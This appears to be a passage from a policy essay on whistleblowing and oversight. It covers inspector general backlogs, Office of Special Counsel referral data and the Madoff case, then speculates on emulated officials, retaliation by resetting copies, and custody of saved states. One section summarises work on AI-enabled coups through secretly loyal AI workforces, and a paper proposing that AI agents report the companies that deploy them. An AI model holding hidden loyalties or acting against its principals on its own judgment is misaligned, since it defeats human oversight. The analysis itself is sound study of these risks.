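Single cases don't show how common neglect is, and the available totals are hard to interpret. The inspectors general's public list has recently contained between about 12,400 and 13,800 open recommendations. Roughly two thirds had been open for more than a year, and at least 2,000 for more than five years.

Lack of authority explains more of this backlog than lack of expertise does, because the auditors have already described each problem and proposed a solution. Some recommendations stay open for legitimate reasons. An agency may need money from Congress, be halfway through replacing a computer system, or have good reason to think the auditors are wrong. The list also doesn't show how many recommendations agencies carried out in the meantime.

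Disclosures can be neglected much earlier, before anyone has investigated them. A federal employee can disclose wrongdoing to the Office of Special Counsel, which also handles retaliation complaints. If the office finds a "substantial likelihood" that the disclosure shows wrongdoing, it refers the matter to the head of the employee's agency, who must investigate and report back. The table comes from the U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025*, with the percentages added.

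| Fiscal year | New disclosures | Referred to agency heads | Referrals as a share of new disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 928 | 27 | 2.9% |
| 2023 | 1,237 | 19 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 1,757 | 28 | 1.6% |
| 2025 | 2,535 | 23 | 0.9% |

Critics see the latest rate as evidence of neglect. POGO's *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* cites a law firm's analysis that found a "stunning decrease" in oversight, using a slightly higher figure of 27 referrals for 2025. By either count, referrals changed much less than disclosures did.

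A low referral rate may only mean that most disclosures are weak. Some employees report policies they dislike, repeat what others have reported, or have no evidence beyond a rumour. The office can also pass a disclosure informally to an inspector general or an agency's lawyers, which the referral figures leave out. In 2025 it referred 23 of 2,535 disclosures, or 0.9%, but that rate alone doesn't show how many serious disclosures it failed to refer. If 1% of the disclosures were serious and well supported, there were about 25, and the referrals might have included nearly all of them. If 5% were, there were about 127, and the office failed to refer more than 100.

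The disclosures that the office refers are usually sound. In 2025 it sent the president and Congress 49 agency reports, and in 30 of them the agency confirmed at least some of the wrongdoing. In one case, employees of the Mine Safety and Health Administration revealed that the agency listed active mines in the Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it skip legally required inspections. But these results don't cover the disclosures that the office turned away. A better test would be for an independent investigator to examine 100 randomly chosen closed disclosures in full.

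Disclosures nearly tripled between 2022 and 2025, but referrals stayed between 19 and 28 a year, which gives some reason for suspicion. At the 2022 referral rate, the office would have made about 74 referrals in 2025. The additional disclosures may have been much weaker, perhaps because many came from employees upset by mass dismissals. Or the office may have been able to handle only about 25 referrals a year, however many good disclosures it received.

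The funding figures partly support the second explanation. The office's last confirmed head, Hampton Dellinger, warned that it would need more resources if its caseload kept growing, Federal News Network reports. Its total caseload then rose 57% in a year, to 9,820. Its funding stayed at $31.6 million, so funding per new case fell from about $5,050 to about $3,220. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *FY 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* requests $31.6 million again. The office still reviewed 97% of disclosures within the 45-day legal limit, which could reflect efficiency or hasty reading.

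A referral doesn't guarantee an answer either. Agencies have 60 days to report their findings, but the office's first published list of overdue reports contained 39 cases, according to department totals in FEDweek. That is more than the office refers in a typical year. Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs had eight each.

### The expertise needed to use a warning

Markopolos's experience suggests that a recipient needs some expertise to benefit from someone else's. The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described a similar problem in business in *Absorptive Capacity* (1990). They argued that a firm's absorptive capacity, its ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it, depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. A company that researches batteries, for example, will be quicker to see why a university's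 battery discovery matters.

Cohen and Levinthal also argued that an organisation's capacity is more than the sum of what its members know. It may rely on a "gatekeeper" who understands outside information and translates it for colleagues, but the colleagues must know enough to use it. Manion was such a gatekeeper at the SEC. He understood the fraud from 2000 onwards, but he couldn't order an investigation or persuade the people who could. Markopolos recalls the New York branch chief telling him that the SEC had economists in Washington with expertise in options. Kotz later recommended training investigators in when and how to ask the SEC's other units for help.

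This case refutes the strong claim that insiders can substitute for an overseer's expertise. The SEC was a specialist regulator with legal powers, yet it couldn't use a detailed and correct warning it received three times. A legislature that knew nothing about finance would probably have done no better. One case can't show how often recipients fail this way, but it shows that expert information can be useless to a recipient who can't recognise its value.

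In defense of the strong claim, the Madoff case probably exaggerates how much expertise a recipient needs when an insider brings direct knowledge. Markopolos was an outsider and had to argue from mathematics, whereas an employee of Madoff's could have told the SEC that there were no trades and advised it to call DTC. But concrete allegations didn't lead to a competent investigation either. In March 2008 the SEC chairman's office received a letter alleging that Madoff kept two sets of records, the more interesting of them on a computer that he always carried with him.

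The case is much weaker evidence against the claim that insiders complement an overseer's expertise. To find Madoff's fraud unaided, the SEC would have needed people who understood options to scrutinise a great many investment firms. Once Markopolos had named Madoff and explained the problem, Garrity needed only several hours at a whiteboard to understand it. An informant can therefore replace much of the expertise needed to find wrongdoing, but not the smaller amount needed to recognise a good warning and choose a sensible way to check it.

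Overseers can put some of that smaller amount of expertise into rules. Kotz's consultants recommended that examiners always verify a sample of transactions with an independent party, and the SEC's examination office agreed. An examiner who follows that rule can catch a Ponzi scheme without understanding options. But an expert has to write the rule, and it catches only wrongs that experts already know how to check for. Beri and Baker recommend giving an AI whistleblower office enough staff and money to sort the tips it receives. The office would also need people who can judge warnings about new kinds of failure, for which no standard check exists.

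Kotz was also considering a rule that someone experienced in the subject should review every tip before the SEC decided to take no further action. This would use scarce experts at the point where tips start to be neglected. A generalist could no longer close a case alone because the argument was too hard to follow, but could still open an inquiry, since a mistaken one usually does no more harm than wasting some work and worrying an innocent firm for a few months.

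## Would emulated officials report one another?

The Securities and Exchange Commission neglected Markopolos's warning, but it did receive one. If an agency's staff were brain emulations, an overseer might never receive a warning, because fifty copies of one person could all miss the same wrong or all keep quiet about it. The first two premises would then fail, since no insider would both recognise the wrong and be willing to report it. There are no emulations to study, so the evidence has to come from arithmetic, theory and studies of people who are loyal to one another.

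### Three explanations for one silence

Suppose a senior official at a tax agency approves false refunds for his friends. Fifty emulated auditors handle the files, and none of them reports him.

The auditors may all be copies of one scanned person, the template. If that person never thought to question a refund with a senior signature on it, the copies won't either, unless their habits have since changed. They would let the refund through without meaning to hide anything. A shared character can also weaken the second premise, for instance if the template noticed trouble but hated confrontation.

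Or the auditors may share a loyalty to the official, the agency or a political cause, even if they aren't copies of the same person. Emulations of fifty different people, all devoted to the same minister, would examine the refunds in different ways, and many would understand what they saw but not report it.

Emulated auditors may also have a common interest in silence. Perhaps the agency pays for their computer time from a budget that Congress would cut after a scandal. They could then share that interest even if they were strangers who disliked both the agency and one another.

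Copies of one person needn't share loyalties or interests. If two copies of an auditor worked for rival agencies, each would willingly expose the other's employer, but both would miss the same kinds of fraud. Copies of a very selfish person might compete fiercely for the same computers.

An overseer needs to know why auditors fail to report misconduct because the remedies differ. Hiring from more templates makes a shared blind spot less likely, but it doesn't address the loyalty of unrelated auditors who all revere the same minister. A reward might persuade auditors who are worried about their budget to speak up, but it won't help an auditor who hasn't noticed anything wrong.

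### What copying does to the odds

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the fifty auditors has a 5% chance of both noticing a given wrong and being willing to report it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. If they are identical copies that always act alike, the chance is only 5%, because either all of them report it or none do. If they are five identical copies of each of ten templates, and the templates decide independently, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

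All three agencies average 2.5 reports per wrong, so the overseer would receive about 250 reports over 100 wrongs from any of them. Independent auditors would spread those reports over about 92 wrongs and the ten templates over about 40, while all 250 reports from the fifty identical copies would concern the same five. An overseer who only counted reports would see no difference between the agencies.

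Real copies would probably act alike on some wrongs and separately on others. The table adds two such cases. Each auditor's chance of reporting is 5% in every case.

| How the fifty auditors decide | Chance that at least one reports |
|---|---|
| All independently | 92% |
| One template, acting alike on half of wrongs and independently on the rest | 49% |
| Ten templates, five identical copies of each | 40% |
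| One template, acting alike on four fifths of wrongs and independently on the rest | 22% |
| One template, always acting alike | 5% |

Even a little independence among copies makes a report much more likely. Copies that act alike on four wrongs out of five are more than four times as likely to produce a report as copies that always act alike. If copies of the same template always act alike, the agency would need 14 templates for an even chance of a report and 45 for a 90% chance.

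These figures assume that every auditor can see the wrong, which is unlikely. *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions* (Dungan, Young and Waytz, 2019) analysed the Merit Systems Protection Board's 2010 survey of federal employees. Nearly 99% of the wrongdoing that employees had observed began or took place in their own work group. The number of templates in the whole agency therefore matters less than the number in the office where the wrong occurs. If only that office can see the wrong, and its five auditors are identical copies of one template, the chance of a report is 5%, even if there are ten templates across the agency. If the five auditors come from five different templates, the chance is 23%.

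### A template that reports

Copying an official reproduces good traits as well as bad ones. If the agency finds a template that reports 95% of the wrongs it sees, fifty copies would together report 95% of them even if they always acted alike. Fifty independent auditors who each report 5% of the same wrongs would together report slightly less, about 92%.

Such a template might be easier to identify than an honest human recruit. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) suggests testing the loyalties of a saved emulation through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of its software. A tester could offer a different bribe to each of a hundred copies started from the same saved state, and each copy would think its bribe was the first, whereas a human candidate would probably suspect a test after a few.

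An agency that only asked a template what it would do, instead of staging the situation, might choose badly, because people don't predict their own behaviour well. In the federal survey, employees who feared reprisal were less likely to say they would report a hypothetical wrong. But among employees who had seen a real one, Dungan and colleagues found that this fear did not predict who had reported it. They also cite a laboratory study in which only 9.4% of people blew the whistle when they had the chance.

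An agency might also pay too little attention to character when choosing whom to emulate. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes a second study by the same researchers, of 150 workers in many professions. The participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they did, and were poor at predicting the importance of loyalty and concern for others. An agency head with the same expectations would spend money on hotlines and training, then choose which auditor to scan based on speed.

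Suppose there is a 10% chance that the testers are wrong about the template and it would never report a real wrong. The chance of a report on any one wrong falls to about 86%, which is still high, but the copies would now all fail together. A manager who commits ten separate wrongs among fifty independent auditors is almost certain to be reported at least once, whereas among fifty copies of the tested template there is a 10% chance that the manager is never reported, however many wrongs there are.

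Adding a second template is an easy precaution. If the agency tests two templates separately, employs 25 copies of each, and lets both groups see every act of wrongdoing, the chance of a report rises to about 98%, and the chance of permanent silence falls to 1%. This assumes that the testers don't make the same mistake with both templates, which they might if they used the same tests.

Who runs the test matters as much as how good the test is, because an agency head who wanted silence could use the same methods to find an auditor who never reports a superior. With human auditors, the head would have to find fifty such people and keep them all, but a single emulation would be enough because it could be copied.

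### A bureaucracy of copies

Shulman, then a visiting fellow at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicted that emulations would tend to form "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims.

Shulman's argument starts with productivity. An employer could save an emulation when it was rested and alert, start a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterward. All the work would then be done by emulations at their best. Most people would object to being the copy, so the method needs emulations that don't mind deletion. Shulman thinks some would accept it, either because they regard a nearly identical copy as a continuation of themselves or because they care more about a cause than about their own survival. If cheap copying drove wages down to the cost of running the computers, even a modest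 productivity advantage would let these emulations price the others out of work.

The same method would keep their values stable. Copies, like people, would change with experience. But members of a superorganism could agree to let fresh copies of the same saved state replace them after a short time, before their values drifted. Shulman concludes that a government could copy such saved states billions of times to staff an "ideologically uniform military, bureaucracy, and police force". There might be one official for every other resident. He observes that these officials could enforce a liberal democratic constitution or create a permanent totalitarian state.

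Shulman doesn't discuss whistleblowing, but his argument fairly clearly implies that members of a superorganism would report a copy that stole for itself, because the theft would harm their shared aims, but would not report a crime that served those aims. If the shared aim were to uphold the law, the agency would be full of excellent informants, who wouldn't fear for their own survival. If the aim were to keep a president in power, an overseer could expect no reports of crimes that served it.

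Replacing officials so often would also make some wrongdoing harder to recognise. In the 2010 survey, 47% of the wrongdoing that employees observed happened frequently, and only 18% happened once or rarely. An auditor who remembers the past year might notice the twelfth odd refund to the same address, while a copy that starts afresh every Monday would see only one and move on. The auditors could leave notes for their successors, but a copy that saw nothing strange would have no reason to leave one.

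### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson, whose work on emulation economics Shulman had drawn on, disagreed in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He accepts that creatures with the same values can coordinate better, "but perhaps not by much", and argues that shared values take a lot of effort to maintain. He observes that in nature and in human organisations, values are well integrated in a single brain or a small team but much less so in a species or a nation. A mind's values may also be hard to separate from the rest of it. When parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences could take a great deal of effort.

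Hanson objects to constant replacement because copies assigned to different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. An employer who relied on a single version would have a worker who was good on average but worse at each task than a specialist. Property rights, contracts and trade can more cheaply provide much of the coordination that Shulman wants. An emulation could agree to the terms of its life, including when that life will end, before anyone creates it.

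This is a strong reply to the idea of a superorganism that governs the world, but a weaker one to the fear that everyone in an office would stay silent about wrongdoing. Fighting a war takes a great deal of coordination, but fifty auditors may be able to conceal a fraud by doing nothing. Hanson adds that all the workers doing some range of tasks would naturally be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and that they would find it a little easier to coordinate on values. Those workers are also the most likely to see wrongdoing in their own office.

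His point that shared values don't guarantee coordination could also work against the overseer. Fifty honest copies might each assume that another had already reported the refunds. Or a copy might report because it realised that the other 49 were reasoning as it was and would probably stay silent if it did. Nobody knows which of these an emulated auditor would think of first.

### How copies grow apart

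If Hanson is right about specialists, most copies would keep their jobs for years and grow less alike. One copy of the tax auditor might spend three years on refunds and another three years on shipping companies. If the first saw a suspicious refund, the second might recognise the bank account that received it. People in different posts learn different facts even if their characters are identical, so assigning copies to different posts helps with the first premise almost immediately.

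Blind spots could last longer. A copy that takes a course in forged documents might lose a blind spot that the other 49 keep, but a tendency to trust authority, if the template had one, might survive any number of courses. Copies could also become more or less willing to report. One that watched an agency punish a colleague might become more timid than its template, while one that saw a report save somebody's pension might become bolder. A reasonable guess is that knowledge would diverge faster than character.

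Copies become more independent as they grow apart. In the table, the chance of a report rises from 22% to 49% when the share of wrongs on which they act alike falls from four fifths to half. But the template's test results also become less informative about a copy the longer it works, because the testers examined the saved state, not the auditor it became after three years among shipping companies. An agency should therefore want its copies to stay similar if their template is well tested, and to change if it is untested.

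### What loyal people do

Police officers show that people can stay silent about one another's misconduct without being copies of one another. In the National Institute of Justice's *Police Attitudes Toward Abuse of Authority* (2000), a survey of 925 randomly selected American officers, most considered it unacceptable to use more force than the law allows, even to control someone who had assaulted an officer. But officers who recognise a wrong may still be unwilling to report it. The National Institute of Ethics' *Police Code of Silence Facts Revealed* (2000) found that 46% of one group of respondents would not tell on a colleague for having sex on duty, and 23% would not tell on one who regularly smoked marijuana off duty.

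These answers concern fairly minor misconduct, and only 42% of the serving officers asked to complete the questionnaire did so. Officers may also stay silent partly out of self-interest, since they depend on their colleagues for help in a dangerous job. But an agency that scanned fifty different officers from such a department as templates might still get very few reports.

Experiments can separate loyalty from some of these other motives. Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, asked 83 people how likely they would be to report offences ranging from stealing a dollar out of a tip jar to fatally stabbing someone. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average answer was 5.3 if the culprit was a stranger, 5.0 for an acquaintance, 4.5 for a close friend and 4.3 for a close family member. People who valued fairness over loyalty were more willing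 to report.

To find out whether the values affected the decision, the researchers had 142 other people write short essays on why justice matters more than loyalty, or the reverse. Those who had argued for justice were then more willing to report, averaging 5.0 compared with 4.5 for those who had argued for loyalty. The essays made more difference when the culprit was someone close. The averages were 4.4 and 3.6 for a family member but hardly differed for a stranger.

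In the last experiment, 157 online workers saw substandard work supposedly done by another worker. Those who had just written about fairness were more willing to recommend blocking that worker and to say that the worker had broken the rules (4.4 against 3.7). Participants believed the decision was real, but they risked nothing by making it, and shoddy typing is much less serious than fraud. The experiments show that loyalty can affect willingness to report, but not how strongly it would do so in an office where a report could end a career.

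Dungan and colleagues used a federal survey to compare 1,764 employees who had reported wrongdoing to someone able to act on it with 1,312 who had seen wrongdoing and kept quiet. The odds of reporting were 32% higher for each extra point of concern for other people, on a five-point scale, and about 12% lower for each extra point of concern about harming colleagues or the organisation, on a four-point scale. The link with loyalty became weaker and less certain when the researchers controlled for how often the wrongdoing occurred and how much it cost. Employees answered after the event, so some may have cited loyalty as a respectable excuse for silence.

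Nobody knows how these results would extend to copies. If people are steadily less willing to report those closer to them, from strangers to brothers, they might be even less willing to report a copy that shares all their memories until recently. But they may also be harder on a copy than on a brother, because they can judge its excuses better.

### Loyal to whom?

Loyalty can encourage reporting as well as discourage it. Bergemann and Aven (2023), in *Whistleblowing and Group Affiliation*, used the same federal survey and an experiment with written scenarios to study close-knit groups inside organisations. Members of such a group were less likely to report one of their own but more likely to report an outsider, apparently because they expected their colleagues to support them. If copies of one template formed close-knit groups, as seems likely, they might often report copies of other templates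 to an overseer but rarely report one another.

The effect also depends on how large a group the insider has in mind. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers choose between loyalties as well as between loyalty and fairness. An employee may report a wrong when thinking of the wider community but hide it when thinking only of the team. Waytz and colleagues similarly suggest presenting whistleblowing as a "larger loyalty" to society. An agency choosing a template might therefore look for someone with a strong attachment to the public or the profession instead of someone with no loyalties.

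Copies in a lineage would also have a shared reputation to protect, more so than unrelated employees do. If one copy turns out to be a thief, employers may suspect the rest. Suppose that employers dismiss 10% of the lineage when one copy reports another's fraud, but 40% when the lineage conceals the fraud and somebody else discovers it. Concealment then leads to fewer dismissals on average if the chance of discovery is below 25%. Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated that about a third of corporate frauds come to light, and at that rate reporting would lead to slightly fewer dismissals. But the lineage might prefer to stop the thief privately, and then the overseer would never learn of the fraud.

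### Loyalties that nobody can see

An overseer can allow for a loyalty it knows about, but a secret one is harder to handle. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar distinguish two dangers in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which is about advanced AI systems, not emulations. A workforce with a singular loyalty serves one person or a small group, and may do so openly. A workforce with a secret loyalty seems to serve its institution but works for someone else.

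They argue that even dictators have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and that those people's reluctance to obey illegal orders has been an important check on power. Replacing them with loyal AI systems would remove that check. A secret loyalty could also spread widely, because a developer might derive a whole AI workforce from a few compromised systems.

An emulated agency that relied on one template would have the same weakness, since if the person scanned were a spy, all fifty copies would be spies. Overseers would have one advantage with emulations that they lack with AI systems, because an emulation would start with the loyalties of a human being whose friends, debts and career an investigator could look into. But a careful spy would report every minor wrong in a staged test and stay silent only to protect its master, so the agency might trust the spy's template most.

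A few secretly loyal officials would do less damage to reporting than to resistance against a coup. Davidson says in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that 10% of a military force might be enough to seize power if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis, whereas a report needs only one honest witness. If five of the fifty auditors were secretly loyal to the official approving false refunds, and the other 45 each had an independent 5% chance of reporting him, the chance of at least one report would fall from 92% to 90%. The five would do far more harm if only they handled his files.

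Today's AI systems are only a weak analogy for emulated officials. Copies of one language model run on the same weights, so they are likely to share faults, but the model doesn't reproduce anyone's brain, and its mistakes may reveal little about a copied auditor's. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI agents should be able to report the companies that make or deploy them. The agents would report in a fixed order, first to the company's compliance staff, then to an independent auditor, and then to a regulator. The paper doesn't test this proposal, and it acknowledges that the proposal is closer to auditing than to whistleblowing, because current machines aren't aware that their work might be illegal or unethical. An emulated official would have that awareness if its template did, but like an AI agent it would run on a computer whose owner might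 be able to inspect and alter it.

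## Protecting and believing an emulated informant

Suppose one of the tax agency's fifty emulated auditors finds the false refunds on a Thursday and reports them. On Friday the agency restarts that auditor from a state saved on Wednesday. The auditor still has its job but no longer remembers the refunds or the report, so it has no complaint to make and will honestly tell an investigator that it has seen nothing wrong.

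Human whistleblowers who lose their careers can often still answer a recipient's questions, which is all the third premise requires. An emulated whistleblower could suddenly lose that ability without ever knowing it.

### Retaliation against software

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who warns that anybody with access to the computer running an emulation could erase or change it. The table shows what four such actions would do to the auditor and its evidence.

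| Action | What the auditor knows afterwards | Where the evidence survives |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Everything up to the pause | In the auditor's memory, if somebody restarts it |
| Return to a saved state from before the discovery | Nothing about the discovery or the report | Only in records and copies that the agency doesn't control |
| Alteration | Perhaps a false version of events | In an earlier state, if somebody outside kept one |
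| Deletion | Nothing, because it no longer exists | Only in records and copies that the agency doesn't control |

Returning an emulation to a saved state would be especially hard to recognise as retaliation, because agencies would have ordinary reasons to do it. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine an emulation called Emma whose developer often returns her to earlier, more productive states. The developer finds that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a holiday. It also erases her memory regularly so that she can't form subversive plans. If an agency reset its emulated staff every night, a manager could erase what an emulation had discovered that day by resetting it a few hours early.

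The contributing factor test would be little help to a reset auditor, which doesn't know there was a report. Somebody else would have to bring the case. Abused emulations of animals can't complain for themselves, and Chomanski suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. A similar rule might suit a human emulation that no longer remembers its grievance. The outsider would need evidence, so the law would also have to require agencies to send a record of every pause, restart and edit to an independent body. A court could then presume retaliation if an agency reset an informant soon after a report or left a gap in the record.

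Threats might frighten an emulation less than a human employee, or much more. Threatening deletion wouldn't deter the emulations that Shulman expects to accept being deleted. But Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expects most emulations to fear that their minds will be stolen, because theft could lead to torture and slavery. An agency head who held the auditor's saved state could threaten to run a thousand copies and mistreat them all.

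### Who holds the computers

Firing a human inspector general, cutting the office's budget and withholding records from it are separate acts, and each can alert Congress. But whoever controls the computers that run an emulated inspector general can stop it, reduce its computing time and block its access to records from a single terminal.

Cutting an emulated inspector's computing time might be the form of retaliation that attracts the least attention. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed. If the agency cut the computing budget by 99%, an inspector that had worked at 1,000 times human speed would slow to 10 times. It would need 100 days to do what used to take one, while the officials it was investigating carried on at full speed. It would still hold its post, so a law requiring notice of a removal wouldn't apply.

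Sandberg proposes giving emulations legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, perhaps with encryption or tamper-resistant machines. Chomanski objects that the people enforcing those rights would be as fallible as the people they were meant to restrain. He would prefer several protection companies that compete for emulations' business, so that an emulation could leave a bad one. This would be difficult for an emulated official, because a tax agency could hardly let an auditor take the agency's files to a company of the auditor's choice. Hanson also expects emulations to earn near-subsistence wages, which would leave them little to spend on protection.

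Chomanski's account of vulnerability is more useful here than his market. He treats people as less vulnerable when more independent parties can supply what they need, and when each has less freedom to withhold it. This favours dividing custody of an informant's saved states among, say, the agency, a court and the legislature. Suppose, for illustration, that each custodian independently has a 10% chance of wrongly agreeing to an edit or deletion, and a 10% chance of being unable or unwilling to help with a legitimate restart. With one custodian, both risks are 10%. If all three must agree to any action, the risk of a wrongful change falls to 0.1%, but the risk of a blocked restart rises to 27%. If any two can act, both risks are about 3%.

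Such a rule protects saved states but not a running emulation, because whoever houses the machine can still cut the power. If the emulation were copied often and each copy went immediately to the other custodians, a power cut would destroy very little. Hanson thinks emulations could archive themselves at least every five subjective minutes, which at 1,000 times human speed means every 0.3 seconds of ordinary time.

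More custodians would also give thieves more places to attack. Eckersley and Sandberg conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014) that the risks of emulation depend strongly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Encrypting each state so that two custodians must combine their keys to read it would help, but only if the defenders' computers are reasonably secure.

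### Testimony from storage

A saved state held by a neutral party gives an emulated informant an advantage that no human has. If an agency alters an emulated auditor on Friday, a court can run a copy saved on Thursday evening and ask what it found. Even ten years later, the copy will remember as clearly as it did that night. Investigators can compare its account with payment records.

A saved state of the informant must date from after the discovery to show what the informant saw, though an earlier state of another emulation can show what that emulation knew. *Rules*, in the law section of Hanson's book, suggests using copies archived just before a key event to infer what an emulation knew and intended. It adds that even shallow mind reading could help courts detect lies.

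Courts could extend this idea to the manager's motive, the hardest question in a retaliation case. Suppose a court starts 200 copies of an emulated manager from a state saved just before he learned of the report. It tells 100 of them about the report and gives all 200 the same working week. If 60 of the informed copies dismiss the auditor and only 10 of the others do, the report probably caused about 50 of the 60 dismissals. The agency would then struggle to argue that the manager would have dismissed the auditor anyway.

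The experiment could still mislead the court. Hanson expects emulations in unusual situations to suspect a simulation and behave especially well, so all 200 managers might be scrupulously fair. The court would also deceive 200 people, most of whom might never have retaliated. Bradley and Saad regard large-scale deception as a serious wrong when it isn't mainly for the benefit of those deceived.

A lawyer could also abuse the ability to restart a witness by questioning copy after copy, changing the wording each time, and presenting only the answer that helped. If each version of the question had an independent 2% chance of producing such an answer, 100 attempts would produce at least one about 87% of the time. Courts would need a record of every run. They would also need to know that nobody had edited the emulation's state before it was stored, and that the emulation was accurate to begin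 with. *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) discusses how to test accuracy. Even a perfect copy can only show what the auditor believed, which may have been wrong.

### What a second copy adds

In the earlier example of the 1,000 offices, one report raised the probability of wrongdoing from 5% to 34%, and a second independent report raised it to 84%. If a second copy of the auditor repeats the first one's evidence and has the same bias, the probability stays near 34%. This is true even if the second copy reads the same files without speaking to the first, because two fresh copies would probably make the same mistake, whereas two human engineers might read a page differently.

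A copy can add evidence by examining different records. Suppose it examines the bank's records instead of the agency's, and confirms the accusation 60% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false. A confirmation then triples the odds that the accusation is true, raising the probability to about 61%. This is still well below 84%, because the copy judges the new evidence with the same habits as the original.

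The recipient must know which informants are copies of one another, because an accuser could use copies of itself to file many reports. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* quotes Sandberg raising a similar problem for elections, asking how to allocate votes if people could stuff ballot boxes with cheap copies of themselves. A public register of lineages would reveal which reports came from copies and help keep judges from hearing accusations against their own copies. Hanson expects favouritism to be a worse problem within lineages than within human families.

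Copying could also give a novice the expert's track record, which novices usually lack. Testers could give copies of the auditor 100 fraudulent files and 100 honest ones. If the copies reported 80 of the fraudulent files and two of the honest ones, a report would be 40 times as likely for a fraudulent file as for an honest one. Starting from the same 5% probability of fraud, a single report would raise it to about 68%. But someone who understands fraud must prepare the files, and the result is weak evidence of how well the auditor detects kinds of fraud that nobody thought to include.

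### Anonymity among copies

Hanson expects each of the most successful lineages to go by a single name, such as "John", and its members to know one another very well. A manager might recognise a John from two sentences of an anonymous report, but wouldn't know which copy wrote it. If 50 Johns had seen the refunds, the manager would have a one in 50 chance of guessing correctly, whereas a distinctive style might be enough to identify a human auditor.

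Copies would lose this protection if only one of them had handled the file, or if the manager was willing to reset all 50. A manager who held their saved states could also restart each auditor from Thursday morning, give it the same files, and watch which one wrote to the inspector general. Keeping the report secret would not prevent this. An informant can remain anonymous only if the manager can't run its saved states, so anonymity also depends on who has custody of them.

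A standard form would hide a John's manner better than a letter would. The informant might enter only a file number and the rule someone had broken. But the form would then leave out the explanation, which may be what makes a technical report convincing.

### Hanson's police spur

An overseer may be able to inspect secret records without waiting for an insider to report. Hanson defines a "spur" as a copy that an emulation makes for a short job, after which the copy retires or ends. In *Rules*, the police put a spur in an isolated computer and let it read private data in detail. The spur reports any violation it finds. If it finds none, it ends, and outsiders learn only that there was nothing to report.

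This is a form of police patrol, and it weakens an agency's usual argument that an inspector would learn too many secrets. The spur could also study the subject before it judged the files. At 1,000 times human speed, it would have nearly six weeks to do so in one hour of ordinary time.

A related arrangement could help an insider whose evidence is secret. Hanson describes a "safe" into which two emulations each put a copy, and from which only one bit, a yes or a no, comes out. *Bits Of Secrets* gives the example of someone who wants to keep an associate away from a party without revealing that the associate's ex will be there. An emulated congressional investigator could similarly send a copy into a safe to hear an intelligence officer's complaint, and get back only "investigate" or "don't". The investigator would have good reason to trust the answer because the copy has the same judgement,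 but the copy might know as little about the subject as the investigator, and the officer could choose which documents it saw.

With either method, nobody can ask a copy that has ended why it said no. An overseer could plant violations in some of the files to measure how many the copies missed. The overseer would also have to limit how many questions the police could ask, because police with unlimited spurs could reconstruct the secrets one answer at a time. Just 20 well-chosen yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

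### Consent and the ending of copies

Hanson expects emulations to see the end of a spur as losing a part of themselves they choose not to remember, rather than as death. Philosophers disagree about similar cases. Shulman cites a 2009 survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical copy elsewhere. More than a third thought, or leaned towards thinking, that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies.

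A spur is a harder case than the machine because nobody keeps its latest memories. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) reports the view that deleting one branch of a person may be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist, but the police spur's memories must not persist if privacy is to be protected. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation with other surviving copies seems at worst like property damage, since its owner can restore it from a backup. A backup made before the inspection would restore the investigator, but without the spur's memories of its six weeks with the files.

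Bradley and Saad disagree. They argue that destroying a person is normally a serious wrong, and that routinely deleting Emma's copies destroys many people. An agency that inspected 1,000 offices a day this way would end 365,000 spurs a year. If each ending had even a 1% chance of being as bad as a death, that would be equivalent to 3,650 expected deaths a year.

Consent may answer part of the objection. The investigator can agree before making the copy, and the copy will at first remember agreeing. But it may change its mind after six weeks, and an agency that then ends it can't claim its consent. Choosing or training investigators who never object would solve the practical problem, but Bradley and Saad would call some of that training brainwashing.

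Retiring the spur could be better than ending it. Hanson thinks running a retired emulation slowly would be very cheap, so the police could keep the spur in a sealed place where it could live but not talk to outsiders. But the spur would still remember the secrets, and it might reasonably regard its retirement as a prison.

### A notice period of 82 years

Even if a recipient believes an emulated informant, the officials it accuses may live through decades before anyone acts. At 1,000 times human speed, the 30 days' notice a president must give Congress before removing an inspector general would last about 82 subjective years. The seven days an agency head has to forward a serious report would last about 19 years. An investigation that took three years, as many did at the Department of Homeland Security, would last 3,000. Emma's performance drops sharply after about a hundred subjective years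 without a reset, so waiting out one 30-day notice period could take up most of her useful working life.

A court could pause an emulated informant, with its consent, until the investigators were ready, which would spare it the long uncertainty that human whistleblowers endure. The court would also have to pause the accused officials, or they would have centuries of subjective time to invent explanations and destroy evidence. If they kept running, they might do less damage outside the agency than that length of time suggests, since a false refund still has to pass through a bank at ordinary speed.

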